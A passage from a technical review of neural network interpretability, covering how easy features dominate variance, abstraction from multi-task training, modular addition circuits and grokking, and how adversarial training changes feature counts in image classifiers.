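Some of this difference may be due to how often the features are on. A feature that is on with probability p contributes p(1 − p)|d|² to the variance. If d stays the same, lowering p from 50% to 10% reduces this contribution by 64%, so the lower variance doesn't by itself show that rare features move the activations less.

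The gap between easy and hard features was larger in deeper networks and hardly depended on width. It also appeared with a different activation function and with several training algorithms. With moderate dropout, however, some algorithms eventually produced networks that slightly favored the hard feature.

### Small signals with large effects

A feature can completely determine an output while explaining little of the variance in the activations, because a large outgoing weight can offset the feature's small size. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations by 3.2 along one direction and the hard feature moves them by 1 along another. If their outgoing weights are 1 and 3.2 respectively, both features change their outputs by 3.2, but the easy feature contributes about ten times as much variance to the activations.

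Lampinen and colleagues added multiples of each feature's direction d to the activations and confirmed that both directions affected the output. Moving the activations along the easy feature's direction reversed the network's answers for that feature without changing any for the hard one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction reversed only the hard feature's answers, unless the change was extremely large, and this took a smaller change than the easy feature required. By this test, the hard feature is as much a part of the network's computation as the easy one.

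Methods that look for the largest components can miss the hard feature. In one network, the two largest principal components were enough to compute the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. In other networks, the hard feature appeared one component later for each additional easy feature. Representational similarity analysis was also misleading. Two networks that had both learned a pair of parity features looked less similar to each other than to networks that had learned only easy features.

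Lampinen and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may have the same problem because they minimize squared reconstruction error. The training objective given earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose one dictionary entry has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and its feature has size m. The autoencoder chooses the value z that minimizes

(m − z)² + λz

For a feature of size m, the best choice is m − λ/2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With λ = 2, a feature of size 3.2 shrinks to 2.2, and one of size 1 shrinks to 0. The researchers didn't test this on trained autoencoders.

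Ignoring variance wouldn't solve the problem. The network's two outputs depend on at most two directions in the 64-dimensional layer, so a method that weighted all directions equally would mostly describe activity that has no effect on the outputs. Interventions help, but researchers usually intervene on features they have already found. *Representation biases* adds that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contributions of others, making that feature look like the only cause. The paper recommends first describing the network's behavior as completely as possible. In the two-feature network, this description would quickly reveal an output that the largest components don't explain.

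One could object that "bias" is the wrong word, since the two features require different computations and there is no reason to expect them to account for equal variance. The 2025 paper accepts much of this objection, but its main concern is that researchers will draw biased conclusions about what a network computes, which can happen whatever one calls the difference in variance.

The paper also gives an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Every intermediate result is encrypted, so a linear readout may find nothing at any step, even though the computation is correct. A system can therefore compute with features that have no readable form. This isn't evidence that trained networks do so, and such schemes are slow, which may be one reason to expect simpler representations in practice.

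### Learning many classifications at once

Adding outputs can also make a network easier to interpret. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes small networks that computed between one and six logic gates on the same two inputs. The number of different interpretations that fitted each network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four. Beyond four, the changes were no longer statistically significant.

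Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied a different benefit, abstraction. They call a representation abstract if a readout learned in one context also works in others. For example, a readout trained to separate red berries from blue ones using only round berries should also work on long ones.

Their inputs depended on five hidden variables, each with a normal distribution. To make the variables hard to generalize from, the researchers first passed them through a network trained to spread them over as many dimensions of a 500-unit layer as possible without losing information. They measured the number of dimensions with the participation ratio

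(Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. It equals 5 for five components of equal variance and was about 190 for the scrambled input. Only about 4% of the units were active at a time. A linear readout trained on half of the possible inputs worked well there but much worse on the other half.

A second network received this scrambled input and had to answer several yes/no questions about the hidden variables. Each question asked whether a random weighted sum of the five variables was positive. Johnston and Fusi then examined the 50-unit layer just before the outputs, using two tests:

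- They trained a linear classifier on a new yes/no question using half of the space of hidden variables, then tested it on the other half.
- They trained a linear regression to recover the values of the hidden variables in one half, then tested it in the other. This is stricter because small distortions in the representation lower the score.

With one question, the layer's activity collapsed to a line that showed little more than the answer. With two, it mostly occupied a plane. Once there were more questions than hidden variables, both scores rose to near their maximum. The researchers also tried harder versions of the training:

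| Training questions | Questions needed for over 90% correct | Questions needed for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of yes and no answers | 9 | 9 |
| Each question applies to half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| One answer per training example | 11 | 14 |

The regression result is surprising because the network received only yes/no answers, never the values of the variables. It also had no obvious need to reorganize its input, since a linear readout of the scrambled input could already predict such answers well.

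### Why the questions share directions

Johnston and Fusi explain the result through the correlations between the correct answers. With answers coded as 1 and −1, the weighted sum behind each question accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in its answers. These weighted sums need only five directions, however many questions there are, because they all combine the same five variables. The remaining 36% is nearly uncorrelated between questions, so each question needs its own direction for that part.

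With ten questions, the five shared directions have an average variance of about 1.6, compared with about 0.4 for the others. With 50 questions, the averages are about 6.7 and 0.4. Training makes the layer before the outputs resemble a linear transformation of the answers, so the shared directions come to dominate that layer.

If this explanation is right, the effect should fail when the questions have little in common. To test this, the researchers divided the range of each variable into two or three parts, which splits the space into 32 or 243 chambers, and made each question a random yes-or-no labeling of the chambers. Networks trained only on these questions didn't develop strongly abstract representations, and finer grids made the representations less abstract.

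These random labels depend heavily on interactions between variables. With 32 chambers, a labeling can contain 32 independent patterns: one constant, five that depend on a single variable, and 26 interactions. A random labeling divides its variation evenly among these patterns on average, so the five single-variable patterns account for only about 16% of it.

When the network learned 15 of the original questions, its representations stayed strongly abstract even if it also learned more than 45 random-label questions. Johnston and Fusi interpret this to mean that the original questions reinforce the same few directions, while each random labeling adds a smaller nonlinear component of its own. Questions with moderately curved boundaries also produced abstract representations.

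The input also matters. For some highly tangled inputs, linear readouts performed poorly even when trained on the whole space. Networks given these inputs passed the classifier test but not the regression test. Johnston and Fusi suggest that a network may need to spread its input over enough dimensions for linear readouts to work before it can compress the result into an abstract form.

### When an optimal classifier must know the position

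Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved that this tendency holds for networks that receive noisy observations. The network receives several noisy measurements of a hidden point after they pass through an unknown nonlinear transformation that loses no information. For each of several straight boundaries, it has to output the probability that the point lies on one side.

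If a network outputs optimal probabilities, we can use them to calculate a point's distance from each boundary. Suppose a hidden point has coordinates x₁ and x₂, and the remaining uncertainty about its position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 in every direction. The network outputs 93.3% for "x₁ is positive" and 69.1% for "0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is positive". These probabilities correspond to 1.5 and 0.5 standard deviations, or distances of 0.3 and 0.1. The first distance gives x₁ = 0.3. The second gives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8x₂ = 0.1, so x₂ = −0.1.

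In general, recovering D coordinates requires at least D boundaries that face in independent directions. The proof depends on the noise because without it an optimal network would output only 0% or 100%, which shows which side of the boundary the input is on but not how far away it is.

The position is also nearly a linear function of the activations. Each output is a sigmoid of a weighted sum of activations, and a sigmoid has almost the same shape as the cumulative normal distribution that relates distance to probability. The weighted sum is therefore roughly a multiple of the distance, plus a constant.

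The theorem guarantees that a linear readout of the position exists, but not that a readout trained in one region will work in another, so evidence for generalization has to come from experiments. With Johnston and Fusi's scrambled input, linear readouts performed well when trained on the whole space but generalized poorly when trained on half of it. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process observations one at a time, and found that readouts did generalize to new regions once there were at least as many tasks as coordinates. Making the coordinates' directions perpendicular took more tasks, though small transformers needed fewer than the recurrent networks did.

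Johnston and Fusi's networks became abstract without any noise, so noise is necessary for the guarantee but evidently not for the effect.

### How interactions in the target reduce abstraction

Abstraction is often incomplete in practice, although earlier theories predicted that it would be perfect after enough training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, worked out a case with two binary features, shape and color. Let s be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c be 1 for red and −1 for blue. The average activations for each combination can then take the form

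m + sS + cC + scX

where S, C and X are perpendicular vectors. X represents the interaction between shape and color, which is XOR. For red objects, the difference between squares and circles is 2(S + X). For blue objects it is 2(S − X). The abstraction score is the cosine between these differences:

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |X|² / |S|²

If there is no interaction component, α is 1, and a shape readout learned on red objects has exactly the right direction for blue ones. If X is as long as S, α is 0.

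The same ratio ν also describes the inputs and the targets. For a two-layer linear network whose readout is always optimal, Yang and colleagues proved that training ends with

α = (1 − √(ν_input × ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input × ν_target))

Suppose each of the four combinations has its own input unit, which makes ν_input 1. The network has to output shape and color, and the researchers add a third output for their XOR. The final abstraction depends on how large the XOR output is compared with the other two:

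| Relative size of the XOR output | ν_target | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here target complexity, meaning interactions between features, directly controls how well a readout transfers. The formula doesn't carry over exactly to nonlinear networks. Yang and colleagues found that abstraction in ReLU networks depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. They also proved that ReLU makes activations less abstract than the pre-activations, and found evidence of this in the large models DINOv3 (images) and Gemma 4 (text). In an image network they trained, abstraction rose and fell during training and leveled off well below 1.

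### Why mixed neurons are useful

Neuroscientists also find neurons that respond to several things at once, a property they call mixed selectivity. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analyzed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of task aspects, and these mixtures varied so much between neurons that they seemed disordered. Yet the researchers could read every aspect of the task from the population's activity, even after removing individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect.

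The advantage comes from nonlinear mixing, in which a neuron's response includes an interaction. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, a review that discusses these results, explains that nonlinear mixing increases the number of dimensions in the population's activity. The number of yes/no classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

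Three binary variables have eight combinations, which can be sorted into two classes in 256 ways. If each neuron responds to a single variable or to a sum of variables, a linear readout with a threshold can perform only 104 of these classifications. It can perform all 256 if nonlinear mixing spreads the eight combinations over seven dimensions.

Mice seem to use this kind of mixing for an XOR task. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, mice had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to decide which way to turn. Some neurons responded to particular combinations of the cues, and a relatively small number of these neurons accurately represented the direction of the reward. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that mixing also makes information more reliable, even when no task requires the combination. Mixed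 neurons are therefore weak evidence that an animal or network has to compute an interaction.

### Mixed neurons and abstract directions together

Adding a small nonlinear component to a linear representation can provide most of the benefits of both mixed selectivity and abstraction. Nonlinear mixing lets a readout make any classification, but a readout learned in one context may then fail in another. Purely linear representations generalize well but can't support XOR.

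Suppose two variables a and b are each 1 or −1, and four neurons represent a, b and their product ab. Each neuron's response is a sum of all three, with different signs, in which the product has a weight of only 0.3. A constant of 1.7 keeps the activations from being negative:

| a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.4 | 4 | 0 | 1.4 |
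| −1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 4 | 1.4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4 |

Each neuron responds most strongly to one combination, so a researcher who studied them individually might describe them as four combination detectors. But simple readouts recover each variable exactly:

a = (n₁ + n₂ − n₃ − n₄) / 4

b = (n₁ − n₂ + n₃ − n₄) / 4

ab = (n₁ − n₂ − n₃ + n₄) / 1.2

The abstraction score for *a* is (1 − 0.09) / (1 + 0.09) = 0.83, so a readout of *a* that is learned when *b* is 1 also works when *b* is −1. The product of *a* and *b*, which determines XOR, can also be read out, but this requires dividing by a smaller number, which makes the result more sensitive to noise. If the product's weight were 1 instead of 0.3, each neuron would be a true detector of one combination, responding equally to the other three, and the abstraction score would be 0.

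Johnston and Fusi believe that this compromise between generalization and flexibility is fundamental to how the brain represents information. They point out that their tests don't depend on how directions line up with individual neurons. Many machine learning measures are designed for cases where each neuron represents one variable, and would not detect the abstract structure in this example.

The example also reproduces the gap between easy and hard features. If all four combinations are equally common, a and b each explain 48% of the variance in the activations, and their product explains 4%. Keeping only the two largest principal components would preserve a and b perfectly and remove XOR altogether.

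## Modular addition

XOR is addition modulo 2, in which 1 + 1 wraps around to 0. Modular addition extends this to a larger modulus p, where (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. For example, (2 + 4) mod 5 is 1, as on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 4. The networks in these experiments receive a and b and output one number, called a logit, for each possible answer c. The network's answer is the c with the largest logit.

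Each logit has to depend on both inputs jointly. With p = 5, the logit for c = 0 should be high for (0, 0) and (1, 4) but low for (0, 4) and (1, 0), and no sum of separate responses to a and b can do that. The inputs also aren't sparse in the way that superposition requires, because the features these networks learn are mostly waves, which are nonzero for almost every number.

### Adding numbers as angles

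Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113. The network had 512 ReLU neurons and an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input using weights that depend on the input. Attention lets the network multiply a quantity that depends on one number by one that depends on the other.

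The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 360°k/p. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way. Attention and the neurons then form products of these values, which give the cosine and sine of the summed angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output weights for each answer c compare this angle with the angle of c:

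cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

This step is a linear readout because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c. The result is 1 for the correct answer and less than 1 for every other answer. For p = 2, the sines are all zero and the cosines are 1 or −1, so the method reduces to multiplying two variables, as in the four-neuron example of the previous section.

For p = 5, a = 2 and b = 4, frequency 1 gives angles of 144° and 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are 0.59 and −0.95. The formulas give a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of 0.95 for the sum, which is an angle of 72°, the angle of the number 1. The logits for the two available frequencies are:

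| c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each frequency gives the correct answer the highest logit, but the wrong answers that come close differ between frequencies, so adding the logits widens the gap. This matters much more for p = 113. With one frequency, the best wrong answer has a logit of 0.998, only 0.0015 below the correct one. The trained network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the correct answer gets a logit of 5 and the best wrong answer gets about 2.6, a gap more than 1,500 times as large.

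### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which expresses the weights as a sum of waves. The map from the 512 neurons to the logits relied almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. When they projected the neurons' activations onto those directions, the predicted waves in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the projections.

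Most individual neurons also depended mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. Replacing these neurons' activations with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and didn't change the accuracy.

The strongest evidence comes from removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Keeping only the ten directions in the neurons' activations halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

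This explanation predicts the effects of interventions, which many of the accounts in earlier sections were not tested on. It is still incomplete, because a weighted sum of the five cosines leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-frequency description well.

### What changes during training

The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking.

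Nanda and colleagues measured two more losses throughout training to see what happened before the jump. The restricted loss keeps only the five final frequencies in the logits, so it falls as the network learns to add with them. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and uses only training pairs, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the remaining memorized solution. The network had built most of the general solution before it performed reliably on new pairs. Calculating the excluded and restricted losses requires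 knowing the final frequencies, so they can be used to explain the drop in test loss afterwards but not to predict when it will happen.

### Adding by averaging

Other networks compute the same function differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the Clock and describes an alternative called the Pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. The Pizza then takes the midpoint between a and b instead of multiplying their coordinates.

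With p = 5 and frequency 1, the midpoint between 2 and 4 is at 216°, half of 144° + 288°. Two other pairs have the same sum, 1 mod 5. The midpoint of 0 and 1 is at 36°, and the midpoint of 3 and 3 is at 216°. All three midpoints lie on one line through the center, and each possible sum has its own line. Doubling the angle of any of these midpoints gives 72°, the angle of the correct answer.

ReLU neurons can double the angle approximately because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting logits are

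|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the center, so the signal is weak. For 2 and 4, the factor is 0.31 at frequency 1 but 0.81 at frequency 2, so a second circle can help where the first gives a weak signal.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention, both trained on addition modulo 59. After they isolated individual circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula about 75%. With one circle, this network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly. With three, it reached 91.4%, while the standard network reached 100%.

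The constant-attention network had three more circles at twice the original frequencies. Doubling the frequency makes opposite points on the original circle coincide, so these circles give their strongest correct signal on exactly the pairs for which the original circles fail. They contribute a weighted sum of the inputs' representations, with no interaction between a and b. They reached 16.7% accuracy on their own, but all six circles together reached 100%.

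Zhong and colleagues changed which of the two methods networks used by mixing trained and constant attention. Networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of trained attention increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The function and the networks' accuracy stayed the same, so knowing both would not be enough to tell which method a network used.

Most networks fit neither account neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two, three and four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, arrangements that Zhong and colleagues left for future work.

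### Is there one underlying algorithm?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the different networks share an algorithm at a more abstract level. The Clock and Pizza formulas both contain cos(w(a + b − c)). But the details vary widely. One-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, which would be 56 for p = 113, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

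A simpler network helps to explain how neurons can form the necessary products without attention. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) studies a network that squares each neuron's total instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose a neuron's total is cos(wa + α) + cos(wb + β), where α and β are fixed shifts called phases. Its square includes the product

2cos(wa + α)cos(wb + β) = cos(w(a + b) + α + β) + cos(w(a − b) + α − β)

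If the neuron's output weights are cos(wc + α + β), its contribution includes cos(w(a + b − c)), which doesn't depend on the phases α and β. The unwanted terms do, so they tend to cancel when the network adds up many neurons with different phases.

Two papers found this kind of alignment in trained networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among waves with aligned phases. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that ReLU networks learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values, but that the output phase still equals the sum of the input phases.

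The second paper also found this structure in networks that hadn't generalized, including some trained on so many wrong labels that their accuracy was only 0.40%. The researchers extracted the phases and used them to build idealized networks, which reached 95.8% accuracy. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. This fits the gradual progress that Nanda and colleagues measured, but the researchers also supplied the clean waves in the idealized networks, so the phases alone don't account for the 95.8%.

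It is less clear why training finds waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that their ability to represent modular addition doesn't explain this, and that earlier theories assumed the Fourier description from the start. The paper instead tries to derive the choice of frequencies from the training data and the first steps of learning.

### When the wrong description makes a network look complex

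Changing addition to multiplication shows how much readability can depend on the analyst's tools. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies about equally, while those trained on addition used only a few. This suggested that the algorithm for multiplication was less interpretable.

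*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent complexity to the choice of Fourier transform. Multiplication becomes addition if one replaces each number with its logarithm. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so the logarithms of 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one adds their logarithms, 1 and 2, and gets 3, the logarithm of 3. This is correct because 8 leaves a remainder of 3. (Zero has no logarithm and needs separate treatment.)

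When the analysis orders the numbers by logarithm, the embedding uses few frequencies and the neurons group cleanly by frequency. The network is the same in both analyses, so the earlier result reflects the transform more than the network's interpretability. An analyst who didn't know the target would have had no obvious reason to try logarithms.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends this approach to networks that learn to combine the elements of other mathematical groups, such as permutations, where matrices take the place of angles.

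*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) also varied the number of inputs, training networks to add two, three, four or five numbers. Grokking occurred in every case but became weaker as the number of inputs grew. This is close to a controlled change in target complexity, which is rare in this field, but the comparison covers how training proceeds, not how interpretable the features are.

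### Counting features in algorithmic networks

When Bereska and colleagues compressed networks that reverse or sort sequences, the entropy-based count of effective features, F, never rose meaningfully above the number of dimensions, N. Before compression, the compiled network for reversing sequences of up to five symbols had 45 dimensions and an F/N of only about 0.3. Transformers trained from scratch gave the same feature counts as the compiled programs, so the result isn't specific to compiled weights.

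Bereska and colleagues also measured F at 100 points while a network learned (a + b) mod 53. The network represented each number with 12 values, had 48 hidden neurons, and trained on 40% of the pairs for 25,000 steps. F dropped sharply just as the network began to generalize. It had a correlation of 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, a separate measure of a network's complexity, although that measure declined more smoothly.

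Bereska and colleagues interpret the drop in F as the moment when the network learned the algorithm and replaced a large table of memorized answers. But in the network Nanda and colleagues studied, the algorithm formed well before test accuracy jumped. If the same was true here, the drop probably reflects the removal of memorized answers more than the learning of the algorithm. It's also unclear how reliably the drop occurs, because the experiment used a single training run.

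F isn't the number of frequencies either. With p = 5 and frequency 1, the points (cos(ws), sin(ws)) for the five possible sums s form the regular pentagon that earlier sections used as an example of superposition. A sparse autoencoder could represent them with five entries such as "the sum is 3", giving an F/N of 2.5. An analyst who knew the algorithm would describe the same two dimensions as a single angle, which is equally exact but involves no superposition.

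### Looking for features that affect the next layer

A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a set of directions, whether or not the rest of the network uses those directions. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) proposed finding directions that affect the next layer and interact with as few of that layer's directions as possible.

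The method starts with principal component analysis, discarding directions along which the activations barely vary and rescaling the rest to have equal variance. It then measures how much a small change along each direction affects each feature of the next layer, averaged over the data. Using these measurements, it rotates the directions to make the interactions sparser, discards those with no effect, and scales the others by their importance. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time.

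Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 but no effect on the next layer, and another has a variance of 1 but determines the answer. Principal component analysis would rank the unused direction first, while the new method would discard it. The new method thus addresses the problem from the previous section, where large, easy features obscured small ones that were equally important.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on five transformers trained to add modulo 113. They examined the ten most important directions in each of three layers, and treated a direction as representing one frequency if a single wave explained more than 90% of its variance. They also counted how many interactions each network needed to stay above 99.9% accuracy.

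| Result across five networks | Local Interaction Basis | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant directions in the middle layer | 3 | about 14 |
| Directions representing one frequency, out of 150 | 74 | 68 |
| The same without one unusual network, out of 120 | 61 | 63 |
| Networks with sparser interactions across attention | 5 | 0 |
| Networks with sparser interactions across the neurons | 3 | 2 |

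The method was clearly better at leaving out irrelevant directions but not at finding directions that represent one frequency. An automatic grouping of the interactions mostly separated the main frequencies (49, 38 and 36) in the network with the clearest results, but didn't do so reliably in the others.

The results were weaker on language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions mostly tracked a word's position in the text, but a random sample of the others had no clear meaning. With either method, the researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions before the loss rose by 0.1. The new method's advantage was small and inconsistent there, but more consistent in TinyStories-1M, a much smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method fails on language models because it assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. This assumption is reasonable for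 a network that adds with a few frequencies, but it rules out superposition.

### Is a frequency an interpretable abstraction?

A frequency in the Clock network counts as interpretable by the definition used so far. Its short description, "the angle of a + b when each step is k/p of a full turn", holds for new inputs and predicts how removing the frequency will change each logit. However, the description applies to a plane, not a single direction. Rotating the cosine and sine directions together within that plane gives another pair that works equally well, so neither direction has a special meaning on its own.

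In a noiseless Clock, one frequency is enough to identify the sum when p is prime, but at p = 113 the correct answer's margin over the others is too small to be useful. The network's accuracy depends on how its five frequencies combine, so an analyst who found only frequency 14 could describe it perfectly and still not understand why the network is accurate.

Some frequencies have a more familiar meaning when the modulus p isn't prime. On a 12-hour clock, frequency 4 depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 3, and frequency 3 only on its remainder after division by 4. For 8 + 11, these remainders are 1 and 3, and the only number from 0 to 11 with both is 7, the correct answer. A prime p has no smaller factors to give such remainders, so whether a frequency seems natural depends on the target's arithmetic as well as on the network.

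### Does everything in a network consist of features?

Some interpretability research assumes that networks consist wholly of features that each have their own direction and can be understood separately. If this strong feature hypothesis were true, a complete list of features would explain the network. Critics accept that many meaningful directions exist but doubt that everything a network does can be divided into such features.

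One of their objections is that a part may have a precise role in a computation without corresponding to any recognizable property of the input or output. For example, a variable that counts the steps of a procedure is useful only within that procedure, and someone who looked only at the inputs that made it large might never work out its purpose. Frequency 14 is a mild example, because the pairs of numbers that activate it most would reveal a pattern but not what the pattern is for.

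A deeper objection is that a system can act on knowledge it doesn't store as a separate variable. A chess program may choose a move because a search through thousands of positions gave it a higher score. The program stores the final score but may have no variable for why the move is better. Explaining behavior by features also requires describing a mechanism at some point. Saying that a network recognizes XOR because it has an XOR feature doesn't explain how the network computes that feature.

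Defenders can reply that the chess example may not carry over to language models, which don't run an explicit chess search each time they produce a word. This is a fair point about the example, but it doesn't establish that language models store everything they use as separate variables. Defenders can also broaden the definition of a feature to include circles and other multidimensional shapes. That would accommodate modular addition, but the hypothesis becomes hard to test if the definition expands to cover each new counterexample. It is also hard to tell a network that doesn't consist of features from one whose features people can't understand.

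Modular addition supports part of the hypothesis. Ten directions account for nearly all of the Clock network's performance, so the network computes with a small set of linear features. But the claim that each feature can be understood separately fails, because explaining the computation also requires the trigonometric identities and the way the frequencies combine.

How much the objection matters depends on what researchers want from a list of features. A partial list can be enough to find and change a particular behavior. But checking every feature on the list wouldn't guarantee that a network is safe, because a harmful tendency could arise from how the parts interact without having a feature of its own.

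## Classifying images with more or less spare capacity

Modular addition has an exact formula, so an analyst can compare a network's computation with it. Nobody has such a formula for recognizing a shirt or a truck, or a list of the features a network needs for the task. Researchers therefore have to vary complexity indirectly, for example by changing the number of classes or the width of the network's layers.

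Bereska and colleagues varied both in a study of adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs that make a network fail. They counted effective features, F, with the entropy formula described earlier.

### A prediction about adversarial training

Adversarial training alters inputs throughout training and teaches the network to answer correctly anyway. A number ε limits the size of the alterations, so a larger ε means training against stronger attacks.

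Elhage and colleagues had suggested that superposition might make networks vulnerable to such attacks. Suppose an output's direction overlaps with those of 100 other features, each at a cosine of 0.1. Changing each of those features by 0.1 moves the output by 1, ten times as much as changing the output's own feature by 0.1. If this is why attacks succeed, adversarial training should reduce superposition on any task.

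Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction on three kinds of network. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) connect every neuron to every neuron in the next layer. Convolutional networks (CNNs) apply the same small filters across the whole image. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer CNN with shortcuts that add the input of a block of layers to its output. The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small color photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10).

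| Network | Images | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with one hidden layer | MNIST | 8 to 512 neurons, number of classes |
| CNN with one convolutional layer | MNIST | 8 to 64 filters, number of classes |
| Deeper MLP and CNN | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | number of classes |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | ¼ to 2 times the standard width |

The tasks had between two and ten classes. The researchers trained networks at several values of ε, then trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer, with four times as many dictionary entries as neurons. They measured F on ordinary and attacked images.

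### Networks that gain features and networks that lose them

The effect of adversarial training on F varied with the number of classes. With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With three, it often rose under moderate training (ε = 0.1) and then fell below its starting value at ε = 0.3. With ten, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers.

The change in effective features also depended on width. Single-layer MLPs with 8 or 32 neurons lost effective features, while those with 128 or 512 gained them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. The gain in the deep layers disappeared in the network with a quarter of the standard width.

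Bereska and colleagues summarized each network by a slope, the change in F per unit of ε divided by F without adversarial training. A slope of 1 means that training at ε = 0.3 raises F by 30%. They then estimated how the slope depends on the task and the network:

| Change | Effect on the slope | Reported uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in classes (2, 3, 5, 10) | −0.745 | ±0.122 |
| Fashion-MNIST instead of MNIST | −1.467 | ±0.156 |
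| One unit of log width, single-layer networks | +0.220 | ±0.037 |
| One unit of log width, ResNet-18 | +31.0 | ±2.0 |

At ε = 0.3, each step up in the number of classes therefore lowers F by about 22% of its original value. This 22% is an average over effects of different sizes, because the effect of adding classes differed between conditions by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.045).

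The comparison of the two datasets is less certain than the table suggests. The paper also gives a t value of −2.405 for this comparison, which implies a standard error of about 0.61 instead of 0.156. The difference is still statistically significant, but barely (p = 0.047).

The ResNet-18 slopes also can't be on the same scale as the others. They approach 80 in the widest network, which at ε = 0.3 would mean a 25-fold increase in F. The CIFAR-10 attacks used ten steps of 2/255, which add up to only 0.08, so these experiments probably used much smaller values of ε. Only the direction of the effect, therefore, can be compared across networks.

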